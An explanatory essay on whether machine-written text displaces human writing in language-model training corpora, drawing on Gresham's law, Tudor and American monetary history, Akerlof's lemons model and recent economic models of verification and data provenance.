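# Does synthetic text drive out human text? Gresham's law, training corpora and the economics of data provenance

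## What it would mean for synthetic text to drive out human text

Synthetic text is text written wholly or mostly by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Human text is text composed by a person, and text that a person wrote and a model then edited is mixed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a good deal of synthetic text has appeared on the web, and the companies that build language models collect much of their training material there. Several writers have used Gresham's law, an old rule about money, to describe what may follow. In their view, cheap machine-written text pushes human writing out of the collections from which models learn, much as debased coins once pushed sound ones out of circulation.

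### How a training corpus comes together

A training corpus is the collection of documents from which a language model learns. Its builders often start with web pages that someone else has collected using a crawler, a program that gathers pages automatically. Common Crawl, a public archive, publishes the results of years of crawling, and *CORTEX* (2026) notes that anyone may use them free of charge for any purpose, including a commercial one. Site owners who want to keep their pages out can say so in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may take.

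Most of what a web crawl collects is unusable. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model of the same name, started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024, about 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, pages full of internal repetition and other junk, leaving 38.8 billion documents before duplicates were removed. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies first, so its figures give an idea of how repetitive a crawl is. That step cut twelve years of snapshots from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites then removed another 2.3 billion.

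Nobody can read forty billion pages, so the builders need an automatic proxy for quality. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a filtering pipeline in which a small language model scores documents for perplexity, roughly how poorly it predicts their wording, and a classifier removes about 3% of the English text as low-quality. The pipeline favours text that looks educational and dense with information.

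In the last step, mixing, builders decide how much of the training text each source will supply (web pages, code, academic papers, court opinions), and they often repeat the best material. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) calls this "quality-aware upsampling". *K2-V2* (2025) keeps a "best of web" subset separate to show the model those pages more often.

A crawler pays nothing for the pages it collects and takes them regardless of who wrote them, whether a chatbot or a travel writer. In monetary terms, it accepts them at par, meaning at the same value regardless of quality or origin. Filters then select pages by features of the text rather than by author. Deduplication reduces a thousand copies of one spam page to a single document, but it keeps a thousand differently worded synthetic pages on the same subject unless a looser comparison catches them. A filter that removes surprising text is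 also unlikely to remove much synthetic prose, because language models write by choosing words to which a model assigns high probability.

Evidence that might settle the question is often lost early in data processing. CORTEX compares its pipeline with four others, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and reports that none of them extracts metadata such as a page's publication date. Olmo 3 keeps only the most recently crawled copy from each cluster of copies. That is sensible for anyone who wants current pages, but it discards the earliest crawled copy, which is the best evidence that a text is older than ChatGPT.

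### The law and its borrowers

Under Gresham's law, bad money drives out good when people must accept both at the same face value. A shopper with two shillings, one of good silver and one mostly copper, will spend the copper one and keep the silver one as long as the baker has to take either.

According to Selgin's encyclopedia entry *Gresham's Law*, good coins also went abroad, or people clipped metal from them until they were no better than the bad ones. Thomas Gresham, a financier, wrote to Elizabeth I in 1558 that good and bad coin cannot circulate together. The economist Henry Dunning Macleod attached Gresham's name to the idea in 1858. People usually repeat the slogan without its condition, which Mundell (1998), in *Uses and Abuses of Gresham's Law in the History of Money*, restores in a chapter heading: "Cheap Drives Out Dear If They Exchange for the Same Price".

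People were applying Gresham's law to online writing well before machines could produce any. A writer in The Bulwark dates a "Gresham's Law of the Internet" to around 1988 and Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The writer says bad postings drive out good because decent people stay away from forums that rude people dominate. *Bad money…* (2026), a post on Seth's Blog, makes a similar complaint about hustlers with imported mailing lists on the newsletter platform Substack. Neither complaint depends on language models, but John Mount, quoted in Curated SQL's *Gresham's Law and AI-Generated Texts*, does apply the law to machine text. He stresses that a text now takes very little effort to produce, while finding out whether it is sound or quietly wrong still takes a lot.

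thesythesis.ai, in *The Bad Coin*, works the comparison out part by part. Human text is the full-weight coin and synthetic text the debased one. The fixed exchange rate is the ranking algorithm that gives a researched article and an imitation of it the same standing, and the hoards are paid newsletters, membership sites and private Discord servers. The essay credits James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, with having already applied the law to content under the name "Gresham's Law 2.0". It cites no article or talk of Grimmelmann's, though, so the attribution is second-hand and best left as unconfirmed.

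*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) takes the comparison less far, using Gresham's law only as a historical analogy. Its argument rests on adverse selection, in which good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell good from bad and pay everyone an average price. The difference is important because the shopper with two shillings keeps the silver one at home knowing which it is, whereas Cao's buyer doesn't know which goods are better and finding out isn't worth it.

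A corpus builder is much closer to Cao's buyer than to the baker, because no law obliges anyone to train on synthetic pages. If synthetic pages are valued the same as human ones, it is largely because they are hard to tell apart, and a cheap enough test could change that. The owner of a human text, however, knows it is human and can hold it back, as the shopper does.

### Dilution, withholding and exit

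"Driving out" can describe three different events, which people tend to run together.

Dilution occurs when synthetic text is added while the amount of human text stays the same, so the human share falls. This happened to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* in the winter of 2022–23. Its editor, Neil Clarke, recalled in Marketplace's *What happens when robots write sci fi* that about 50 apparently machine-written stories arrived in December and twice as many in January. By 20 February the magazine had received more than 500, and it closed submissions that day. It had been on track to receive as many synthetic stories as genuine ones. There was no shortage of human stories, but the total number of submissions had become a problem.

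Withholding means human text still exists but its owners keep others from collecting it freely. A food writer who moves ten years of recipes from an open blog to a subscribers' newsletter is withholding them.

Exit means that people stop writing because it no longer pays. The food writer takes a job in a restaurant, and the recipes they would have published next year, whether free or behind a paywall, are never written.

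Withholding text is the closest match to hoarding coin. A hoarded shilling keeps its silver and can be spent again when the terms improve. Selgin notes that marking down the bad coins, as Elizabeth did, can bring good ones back into circulation. Recipes behind a paywall could return in much the same way. Licensing text to an AI company looks more like exporting coin, since the text moves from a place where all text has the same price, zero, to one where its quality counts.

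The match is not perfect. A page that Common Crawl copied in 2015 can remain in the archive after its owner puts up a paywall, so withholding mostly deprives a corpus of new text. Owners may also block crawlers for reasons unrelated to synthetic text. A publisher that has spent heavily on an article has reason to block crawlers whose operators pay nothing for it, even if there is no synthetic text on the web. A count of sites that block crawlers therefore cannot show, on its own, that bad text is driving out good.

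Exit, in which people stop writing, loosely resembles a mint to which nobody brings good metal any more. It is harder to observe than withholding, because unwritten pages can't be counted, and harder to reverse. It may also affect some creators more than others. In the economic model of *Market Design for AI* (2026), an AI company that underpays for data weakens the incentives of original creators more than those of imitators, whose work largely repeats what others have already supplied. Original creators, such as domain experts and premium publishers, also tend to have other sources of income. Their contributions then drop out of training sets, which could mean either that they withhold the work or that they never produce it.

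All three events can produce the same headline number. Take an invented year in which 100 new pages would normally appear, 90 of them human:

| Event | Human pages written | Human pages open to a crawler | Synthetic pages | Synthetic share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Dilution: 80 more synthetic pages | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Withholding: owners close 80 pages | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
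| Exit: writers drop 80 pages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A rising synthetic share is thus evidence of dilution at most. Dilution requires the fewest assumptions because synthetic text is clearly arriving. Establishing withholding or exit would also require counting human pages, both open and closed.

Books show how far apart the two kinds of count can be. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and that books containing AI text made up more than half of the 2025 total. That sounds like displacement. But if the total tripled, the books without AI text still outnumber everything released in 2022 unless the AI share has passed two-thirds. At a share just over half, they would have grown by nearly 50%. (Synthetic books that the detection missed would bring this down.)

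The share of synthetic text also depends on what one counts. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) covers 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books sold on Amazon and finds that those with substantial AI text make up a larger share of the catalogue than of sales. Buyers therefore encounter proportionally less synthetic text than the catalogue contains, but a crawler does not, because it collects pages whether or not anybody reads them.

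### Synthetic text by accident and on purpose

Some synthetic text enters a corpus unnoticed, as when someone publishes a blog post written by a chatbot and a crawler collects it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that there is no easy way to tell such text from human text once it is online. The Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo told the magazine that scraped synthetic text adds to the human text that builders already have and does not replace it, so the effect is dilution. Yarin Gal of Oxford added that people leave out much of a chatbot's false or senseless output when they post, so humans have partly filtered the text before a crawler finds it. Even so, this unlabeled text is the main source of worry about model collapse, the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models, which begins with the loss of rare content.

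Developers add other synthetic text to a corpus deliberately. Collecting human text is expensive, and for some languages there is little to collect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives Greek as a case where researchers have generated training text to make up the shortage. Because they know which text they generated, they can score it, discard the worst of it and decide how much weight to give the rest. But such text tends to cluster around the most common patterns and lose the variety of natural writing.

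Gresham's law is a poor fit for synthetic text that developers choose deliberately, because they aren't taking it by mistake or under compulsion. If a developer prefers a well-made synthetic textbook to a mediocre human web page, that is ordinary competition between substitutes. Selgin makes the same objection about money. Banknotes that anyone could redeem for coin replaced coin because people thought they were just as good, and Selgin does not count that as Gresham's law.

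The label "synthetic" is a poor guide to harm. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) argues that the risks differ with the kind of synthetic data and its use, and asks policymakers to examine whether the data rests on valid assumptions about the real world. Synthetic text is also hard to separate from human text. *K2-V2* mentions curation methods in which language models refine a corpus as well as score it, and a human page that a model has rewritten for training is a mix of both.

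### Why a buyer would pay for provenance

Provenance is the record of who or what made a document, when, and how it has changed since. For an article, it might be an editor's drafts, a contract with a named author or a dated copy in an archive. With such a record, a corpus builder could separate human text from synthetic text that would otherwise go unnoticed, without guessing from the wording.

That is worth money to a buyer of training data. Gal advises AI companies not to train on synthetic data they generated themselves, and a company can't follow that advice without knowing which pages those are. Human text is also running short. The research institute Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of new text to train on between 2026 and 2032, Communications of the ACM reported. A buyer who pays for a million documents would like to know how many add to that supply and how many are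 a chatbot's rewording of what the buyer already has.

*The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) turns this into a market model. Each producer's data has a provenance score from 0, for pure model output, to 1, for pure human origin, with mixed text in between. The paper assumes that an extra unit of human data becomes more valuable as contamination of the market rises, and justifies this as an empirical regularity. If this holds, proof of human origin should fetch a higher price as the web fills up with synthetic text.

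If buyers paid for provenance, human and synthetic text would also stop trading at par. Owners who could prove that their text was human could charge for it, whereas a free crawl pays them nothing, so they would have a reason to release text they had withheld from crawlers. But the proof has to be hard to fake. Cao points out that producers who benefit when buyers cannot tell the difference have no reason to reveal how they work, so buyers can learn little from a label that sellers attach to their own goods unless an audit or a penalty backs it.

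## Monetary history: when bad money displaced good

Economists have argued for forty years about how often bad money drove out good. The argument is relevant to text because it concerns when something cheap can displace something expensive. Much of the evidence comes from Tudor England, where Thomas Gresham saw the problem firsthand.

### The Great Debasement

Henry VIII needed money for wars against France and Scotland, and in 1544 he began issuing coins with less silver in them. The government of his son, Edward VI, went further. Li (2025), in *After the debasement (1544-51)*, gives the mint's terms at each stage, from which one can work out the Crown's cut:

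| Date | Purity of the silver coins | Pure silver in £1 of coin | Crown's cut of each £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1526 | 92.5% | 153.4 g | 2% |
| June 1544 | 75% | 116.6 g | 18% |
| April 1545 | 50% | 77.8 g | 42% |
| April 1547 | 33.3% | 51.8 g | 56% |
| August 1550 | 50% | 51.8 g | 44% |
| April 1551 | 25% | 25.9 g | 58% |
| October 1551 | 92.1% | 114.6 g | 2% |

Purity alone can be a misleading measure of debasement. The coins of August 1550 were purer than those of 1547 but also lighter, so a pound's worth held no more silver. The mint's terms had already worsened in May 1542, and *The Coinages and Monetary Policies of Henry VIII (r. 1509-1547)* leaves open whether the debasement began in 1542 or 1544.

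The Crown made about £1,285,000 from the operation. Minting rose 2.8-fold, according to figures in *The Debasement Puzzle, Gresham's Law, and a Theory of Coinage* (Jin and Zhu, 2014), and the mint supplied a quarter of royal revenue. People brought silver to the mint, even though it kept more than half of it, because they got back coins with a higher total face value. On Li's figures, a person who handed in £1 of the 1526 coins in April 1551 would have received about £2.47 in new ones. The new coins held far less silver in total, but that didn't matter as long as shopkeepers took them at face value.

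In a hypothetical case, a good coin and a bad coin each weigh 10 grams and pass for a shilling, but the good one holds 9.25 grams of silver and the bad one 2.5. Someone who owes a shilling can settle the debt with either, and saves 6.75 grams of silver by paying with the bad coin. This incentive exists only while the two coins pass at the same value. If shopkeepers start to count one good coin as 3.7 bad ones (9.25 divided by 2.5), the debtor gives up the same amount of silver either way, and both coins can circulate.

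In 1526 the astronomer Copernicus, commenting on a Polish currency reform, described how goldsmiths sorted coins. They picked out the old coins, melted them and sold the silver, profiting from people who knew less than they did. When the old coins had nearly gone, they took the best of what remained. *The Tale of Gresham's Law* (Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau, 2005) quotes the passage.

Gresham was the Crown's agent in Antwerp, where he raised loans and tried to hold up the exchange rate of the pound. In 1558 he wrote to Elizabeth that because of the debasement "all your ffine goold was convayd ought of this your realm". He blamed bad silver for the loss of good gold. He described the debasement as a fall from six ounces fine to three. Dutu and colleagues take these figures to refer to gold, but out of a twelve-ounce pound they match the silver coins, which went from 50% to 25% fine. English gold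 never fell below 83%. Gresham advised Elizabeth on restoring the coinage and told her to borrow as little as possible abroad. She cut the face value of the bad coins and began replacing them in 1560.

When Macleod named the law three centuries later, he credited Gresham with discovering it and repeated the claim that good and bad money cannot circulate together. Mundell rejects both points. Nicholas Oresme, a French bishop, had stated the law clearly two centuries before Gresham, and good and bad coins have often circulated side by side.

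### How much of the good coin disappeared

England after 1551 offers a rough test of Macleod's version. The mint had resumed striking fine silver, while a large stock of base coin remained in use. If the two could not circulate together, the fine coins should soon have disappeared.

Most of the good coin stayed in circulation. In 1559 Thomas Stanley, a mint official, estimated that £470,000 of the gold and fine silver coined since the debasement was still circulating, alongside £1.2 million of base silver. Li puts the mint's output of good coin in those years at about £524,000. If all of the missing £54,000 was silver, 14% of the fine silver had gone. Up to 36.5% of Edward's fine silver had disappeared, but only about 3.4% of the silver coined under his successor, Mary.

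These numbers are uncertain. The mint's accounts survive for only thirty months of the period, and Li fills the gaps from a Privy Council estimate and from the mint's output early in Elizabeth's reign. Stanley also used round figures. An error of £10,000 in his total for Mary's coins would exceed the whole shortfall for her reign.

It was also a mild test, because the government had halved the face value of the base coins in August 1551. After that, the coins of 1547 to 1550 held about 90% as much silver as new fine coins of the same face value, so people had little to gain by hoarding the fine ones. The basest coins, from 1551, still held less than half as much. The halving also cut the country's money supply by about half, which made it costly to leave any coin unspent.

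Mundell's version of the law allows for this. He argues that good coins leave circulation only when there is more money than people need. If a town's trade requires 100 coins and the town has 60 bad ones, 40 good ones stay in use, even if their owners would rather hoard them. The survival of most of the fine silver is therefore strong evidence against Macleod's wording but very little against Mundell's.

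For the debasement years, Li uses the exchange rate between London and Antwerp. Before 1544 a pound bought about 27 Flemish shillings. The loss of silver alone should have lowered the rate to about four and a half shillings by 1551, but the lowest it reached was 12 shillings and 9 pence, in July of that year. Li attributes the difference to merchants, who could judge coins and kept settling their bills in gold and the better silver. A calculated rate that assumes they did so follows the real one more closely than a rate based on the newest coins, though with a lag of eighteen months or more. The calculation also assumes that merchants paid two-thirds of each bill in gold, a share taken from a decree for the Low Countries, so it is only indirect evidence of the coins they held.

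An earlier version of the study, Li's *After the Great Debasement, 1544-51* (2009), called Gresham's law "rather ineffective" in Tudor England. The 2025 version calls it "partial and conditional", which fits the figures better because about a third of Edward's good silver does seem to have disappeared while people still distrusted the coinage.

### Gold and silver in the United States

The American case involves two metals and a far smaller gap. Under bimetallism, a government fixes the prices of gold and silver in its currency, and therefore the ratio between them. The US act of 1792 defined the dollar as 24.75 grains of gold or 371.25 grains of silver, a ratio of 15 to 1. France, the dominant monetary power, returned to 15½ to 1 in 1803.

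An ounce of gold was worth 15 ounces of silver at the American mint and 15½ in France. A dealer who shipped gold abroad made 3.3% before costs. Mundell reports that the United States was in practice on a silver standard for its first four decades, and that Congress heard constant complaints about the lack of gold coins.

In 1834 Congress cut the gold dollar to 23.2 grains, which made the ratio 16 to 1 and reversed the trade. A dealer could now take 15½ ounces of silver abroad and return with an ounce of gold that the American mint valued at 16 ounces of silver. Gold came in and silver dollars disappeared, since the "bad" money was whichever metal the mint overvalued.

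Some people at the time blamed paper money for the missing gold, according to Econlib's *Change of the Legal Ratio by the Act of 1834*. Paper can't be the whole explanation, because state banks' notes were still circulating in the 1850s, well after the gold had returned. In 1853 Congress used the same mechanism, reducing the silver in small coins so that they were worth more as money than as metal. According to Econlib's *The Gold Standard, 1853-1873*, these coins served very well for small payments alongside gold.

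In 1717 Britain priced the gold guinea at 21 silver shillings, which valued gold at about 15.2 times its weight in silver. The Dutch and French ratio was 15 or lower, so silver was worth more there. Dealers exported the heaviest silver coins, and by 1760 crowns had almost entirely disappeared. Some silver remained in Britain. Selgin points out that people clipped or wore down these coins until their silver was worth no more than their face value, so they could circulate alongside gold.

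### Is it a law at all?

Rolnick and Weber (1983), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, thought such stories had been too easily believed. They wrote in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy* that the law has "no convincing explanations and many overlooked exceptions". The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 1986. Their cases included England's two-metal coinage and several episodes from nineteenth-century America. In California during the Civil War, for example, gold remained the standard money while greenbacks, the federal government's paper dollars, passed at a discount.

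In *Gresham's law or Gresham's fallacy?*, a version of their argument for the bank's *Quarterly Review*, Rolnick and Weber reject the usual defence of the law, that it applies only if the mint fixes the exchange rate. They object that nobody has plausibly explained how the mint's price could coexist with a different market price. If gold is worth more in the market than at the mint, anyone who trades at the mint's ratio gives other traders a profit, and will soon stop.

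They expect good money to stay in use at a premium unless the premium is too awkward to pay. A 3% premium is 30 cents on a ten-dollar gold piece but only three-tenths of a cent on a dime, which isn't worth the trouble. Undervalued small change should therefore disappear while large coins keep circulating. The American silver quarter fits this well. Dutu and colleagues note that it quickly left circulation once the mint introduced a cheaper alloy quarter in 1965.

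Robert Greenfield and Hugh Rockoff replied in 1995 with *Gresham's Law in Nineteenth-Century America*. According to Li, they re-examined the same three American examples, found no strong evidence against the law, and concluded that bad money had driven out good.

The evidence is hard to interpret partly because it is unclear what counts as circulation. A quoted premium on gold coins shows that somebody would buy them, perhaps to ship abroad, but not that people were spending them in shops. The shortage of gold before 1834 is hard for Rolnick and Weber to explain, since gold coins were large enough to carry a premium. California is just as hard to explain for anyone who thinks the law holds everywhere.

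Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, attributes the law to penalties. It can hold even if the mint does not trade at the official rate, as long as sellers risk punishment for quoting one price in good coin and another in bad. Buyers then have no reason to offer good coin, and sellers, who expect to be paid in bad, set their prices accordingly. Selgin calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than they could have been.

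Tudor law fits the description. People who refused the king's coin at its official value faced fines and prison, and an act passed during the debasements forbade taking or passing coin above the proclaimed rate. Prices also seem to have behaved as Selgin would expect. *The Great Debasement and English overseas trade* (Li, 2026) found that wool and cloth prices rose about as fast as the pound fell.

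This account also fits California, where local authorities refused to enforce the federal law that made greenbacks legal tender. Selgin adds an earlier Californian case, in which private mints competed after the gold rush to supply gold coins that nobody had to accept, and the mints with the better coins won.

Penalties often failed, which is a problem for any account that rests entirely on them. Mundell writes that Dionysius of Syracuse threatened death for refusing his overvalued coins, but that the coins soon fell to the value of their metal. In 1577 the French court that supervised the mints admitted that the king had been forced to raise the official rates of coins to match what his subjects were already paying.

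Mundell's version of Gresham's law covers more cases because it requires only that both kinds of money pass at the same price, whether by law or by convenience. He argues that the notes of the new Bank of England drove an equal quantity of good coin abroad in the 1690s, although the notes did not become legal tender for more than a century. Selgin's objection about redeemable banknotes applies to this example.

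Mundell also uses buried coins as evidence. The historian Sture Bolin studied 150 Roman hoards, holding more than 82,000 denarii, from a period when the coin's silver content kept falling. Hoards in Germany, the Balkans and Britain contained vast numbers of older coins from the Republic. The hoards are good evidence of which coins people chose to save, but they can't show how much good coin stayed in use, because the coins people spent weren't buried.

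### When the seller cannot tell

Coins can also pass at par without a penalty if the people taking them can't tell them apart. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint near that of her rival, the Count of Flanders, and had it copy his coins with slightly less metal. The Count's monetary officer complained that simple people mistook one coin for the other because the difference was so subtle.

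Velde, Weber and Wright (1999), in *A Model of Commodity Money*, built a theory of Gresham's law on this kind of ignorance. Bignon and Dutu (2007), in *Coin Inspection Technology and Commodity Money*, set the model out in full. No enforceable official rate exists. Each buyer holds one coin, light or heavy, and knows which it is. Buyers meet sellers at random and make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Sometimes the seller recognises the coin, and it then buys a quantity of goods that matches its own value: q_H for a heavy coin, q_L for a light one. When the seller doesn't recognise it, the coin buys only an average quantity,

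q̄ = π q_H + (1 − π) q_L,

where π is the heavy coins' share of the coins that buyers are willing to spend unrecognised. The owner of a heavy coin accepts these terms only if the benefit of consuming q̄ is at least q_H, the value of keeping the coin.

If half of the coins in the earlier invented example are heavy (worth 9.25 grams of silver) and half are light (worth 2.5 grams), a coin that sellers can't recognise buys 5.875 grams' worth of goods. A buyer who badly needs bread may spend a heavy coin at that rate, but one who can wait will keep it. If every owner of a heavy coin waits, sellers know that any coin they can't recognise must be light, and they offer only 2.5 grams' worth of goods for it.

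The model has several possible outcomes. Heavy and light coins may both circulate "by tale", at the same price whenever sellers can't tell them apart. They may instead circulate "by weight", with owners offering heavy coins only to sellers who recognise them. This second outcome is Gresham's law in the model. A third possibility is that only light coins circulate.

Tudor evidence fits the idea that it matters whether people can tell coins apart. The Earl of Bedford complained that ordinary country people could not distinguish the 50% silver coins from the 25% ones. But the fine coins looked quite different from both, and Li gives this as one reason so many of them stayed in circulation.

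Later models change the result by letting owners of good coins show that their coins are good. In Bignon and Dutu's model, owners can pay for certification. When sellers rarely recognise a heavy coin, owners pay the fee and the Gresham outcome disappears. It survives only where recognition is good, because waiting for an informed seller then takes less time. In *Signaling in a Model of Currency Circulation under Private Information* (Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau, 2007), owners can instead prove quality through the offer itself. They ask for fewer goods in return for a smaller chance of parting with the coin, which the owner of a bad coin would not want to copy. Good coins then keep their own price but change hands less often. If recognition becomes too poor, people mint only bad coins.

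All these models let a person hold just one coin at a time. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out the choice central to Gresham's law, in which someone with both coins spends the bad one. Jin and Zhu allow people to hold several coins. Their traders can see exactly what each coin contains, and use heavy coins for large payments and light ones for small, much as people use different banknotes. Old and new coins then circulate together for years after a debasement, and bad coins don't always displace good ones, even in the long run.

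### The conditions for Gresham's law

The historical record supports Gresham's law when good and bad money must pass at par. Florence began minting its gold florin in 1252 and never tried to impose an unrealistic value on it. Merchants priced it as they liked, and it stayed in circulation.

Gresham's law also requires that the good money have a better use elsewhere, such as being melted down, spent abroad or sold to a buyer who knows what it is worth. Modern cash mostly has no such use. Crisp and dirty banknotes are both worthless as raw material, so people gain nothing by saving the crisp ones.

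Finally, something has to keep good and bad money trading at par, because traders who can tell them apart and are free to act on the difference will charge more when paid in bad money. Revolutionary France threatened death to anyone who refused to trade its paper assignats at face value, and people hid their silver and gold coins. The Duchess of Brabant needed no such threat because the coins were hard to tell apart. Tudor England had legal penalties, and its public also struggled to judge the money. For small change, the inconvenience of charging a premium may be enough to maintain par.

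Even where all these conditions hold, bad money drives out only as much good money as it can replace.

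## Economic models of displacement

The Duchess of Brabant's copies passed at full value because people could not tell them from the Count's coins. Economists have a theory of what happens in markets for goods when buyers cannot tell better goods from worse ones.

### Lemons and coins

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner knows whether a car is a lemon but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at one price that reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than accept that price. Once they stop selling, the average car on the market is worse and buyers offer less, so owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

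The process can destroy a market. In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only cars of quality 1 or less are for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. Cutting the price doesn't help, because at any price p the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and are worth only ¾p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

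Akerlof described bad cars driving out good ones as a modified reappearance of Gresham's law, though he called the analogy "instructive, but not complete". Bad cars sell at the price of good ones because buyers can't tell them apart, whereas bad coins pass at the value of good ones even though both sides presumably can. This difference is less clear in the coin model of Velde and colleagues, where people often fail to recognise the coins they are offered.

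The difference matters most for the choice of remedy. Even if every Tudor shopkeeper could have tested coins perfectly, debtors would still have paid in bad coin as long as the law punished anyone who refused it. Perfect inspection would save the used-car market, because buyers would then pay more for good cars. Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau find in *On the Recognizability of Money* that society gains as coins become easier to recognise, but traders in their model are free to exchange heavy and light coins on different terms. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Brand names work partly by deterrence, because a customer who gets a bad product can avoid the brand next time.

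The owners in Akerlof's model also keep their cars, which corresponds to withholding text. Because the number of cars is fixed, his numerical example does not cover exit, which requires a model in which people decide whether to produce at all.

### A crawler that pays nothing

Akerlof's lemons model fits web crawling poorly. In his model, buyers pay according to the quality they expect, so the price falls as lemons arrive. Crawler operators paid nothing for text before ChatGPT and still pay nothing. If they could detect synthetic text perfectly, their corpora would improve, but writers would still earn nothing. Being unable to tell human from synthetic text makes it harder to select pages, but it isn't why the two have the same price.

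Gresham's law fits better when applied to site owners, who know which of their pages people wrote, much as a shopper might know which of two shillings is debased. But the shopper has to pay the baker with one of the shillings, whereas a site owner can withhold every page from crawlers.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes creators' incentive to withhold training data. If creators aren't paid for their data and may opt out, they have no reason to share it, because sharing improves a competitor without adding to their own sales. This argument assumes that the model competes with the creators, but it holds even if the corpus contains no synthetic text.

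The lemons model applies better where writers are paid. A reader choosing a newsletter, an advertiser paying for visits or a company buying a licence rewards text according to its estimated worth, and many poor imitations can lower that estimate. Synthetic text may therefore reduce the supply of human pages through the market for readers. Crawlers then find fewer human pages, although the terms on which they collect text have not changed.

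### When checking stops being worthwhile

Cao adapts the lemons model by adding the cost of finding out which of two types a work is. One type embodies years of human learning and the other relies mainly on generative tools, though producers of both may use AI. Treating the two types as human and synthetic text is a simplification, since people can also write quickly and carelessly.

A buyer values the first type at q_H and the second at q_L, and the gap between them is Δq. Checking one item costs c_v. The reliability of the check is g, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (always right). Checking is worthwhile when

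g · Δq ≥ c_v.

Suppose human work is worth 10 and synthetic work 2, a gap of 8. A check with g = 0.5 is then worth paying for if it costs 4 or less.

Cao's examples show that either side of the inequality can determine whether people check. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, which raises the stakes enough for lawyers to check. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, face no such penalty. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 submissions to the 2026 conference. Three to five reviewers had already read each of those papers. Any of them could have looked up a single reference, but checking every reference in every paper would have taken more time than they had.

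When checking isn't worthwhile, every work earns the same pooled reward,

p̄ = λ q_H + (1 − λ) q_L,

where λ is the human share of the pool. Writers whose costs exceed p̄ leave. Their departure lowers λ, which lowers p̄, and more writers may then leave.

In an invented example, ten writers each produce one work worth 10, at costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Synthetic works are worth 2 each. Nobody checks which works are synthetic, and a writer keeps writing if the reward at least covers the cost.

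| Synthetic works | Writers | Human share | Pooled reward | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | (100 + 20) ÷ 20 = 6 | Writers with costs of 7 to 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 37.5% | (60 + 20) ÷ 16 = 5 | The writer with a cost of 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 33.3% | (50 + 20) ÷ 15 = 4.67 | The writer with a cost of 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 28.6% | (40 + 20) ÷ 14 = 4.29 | Nobody |
| 40 | 10 | 20% | (100 + 80) ÷ 50 = 3.6 | Writers with costs of 4 to 10 |
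| 40 | 3 | 7% | (30 + 80) ÷ 43 = 2.56 | The writer with a cost of 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 4.8% | (20 + 80) ÷ 42 = 2.38 | Nobody |

With ten synthetic works, the process stops when four writers remain, and with forty it stops when two remain. The six writers who leave in the first case would have produced work worth 60 at a cost of 45, so society loses 15. Akerlof likewise argues that the cost of dishonest trade includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

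The spiral need not drive out every human writer. The pooled reward can't fall below 2, the value of a synthetic work, so writers with costs of 1 and 2 stay no matter how many synthetic works are added. Cao concludes in an appendix that the human share can fall to zero, but this result depends on the assumption that every human work costs more to produce than a synthetic work is worth.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the two writers with the lowest costs in the example had never existed, ten synthetic works would be enough to drive out every human writer. The other eight would earn 5.56 each, which covers the costs of only three. Those three would then earn 3.85 each, which is enough for only one, and the last would earn 2.73 against a cost of 3 and quit. The two low-cost writers had kept those with costs of 3 and 4 in business by holding up the average. On the web, the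 low-cost writers might be hobbyists, or academics whose universities already pay them. Cao accepts that subsidies, reputation or enjoyment of the work may keep some people writing.

Cao also argues that better models make the problem worse, since a smaller quality gap gives buyers less reason to check. The inequality supports this, but better synthetic works also raise the pooled reward, which keeps more human writers in the market. If synthetic works were worth 8 instead of 2, ten of them would drive out only two of the ten writers. In this model the most harmful synthetic text is poor text that is hard to recognise.

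Cao describes human writers competing on price against work that costs almost nothing to make, but in the formula buyers always pay the full average value, however much cheap text is available. If competition pushed the price below that value, good synthetic text could drive out many more writers than the example suggests. The model also doesn't specify how many synthetic works there will be. As long as each one earns more than it costs to make, people have a reason to make more, so the number should keep growing until something else limits it, such as a platform's rules.

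### The pool does not stand still

Cao's simple test for whether checking is worthwhile treats the composition of the pool as fixed, although the whole argument is about how that composition changes. The appendix gives a fuller condition, V(g, λ, Δq) ≥ c_v, in which the benefit of checking also depends on the human share, λ. One version of V is g · h(λ) · Δq, and the main text sets h(λ) to 1 to make fields easier to compare. Setting it to 1 can't be right at the extremes, because a check has nothing to find if every work in the pool is human.

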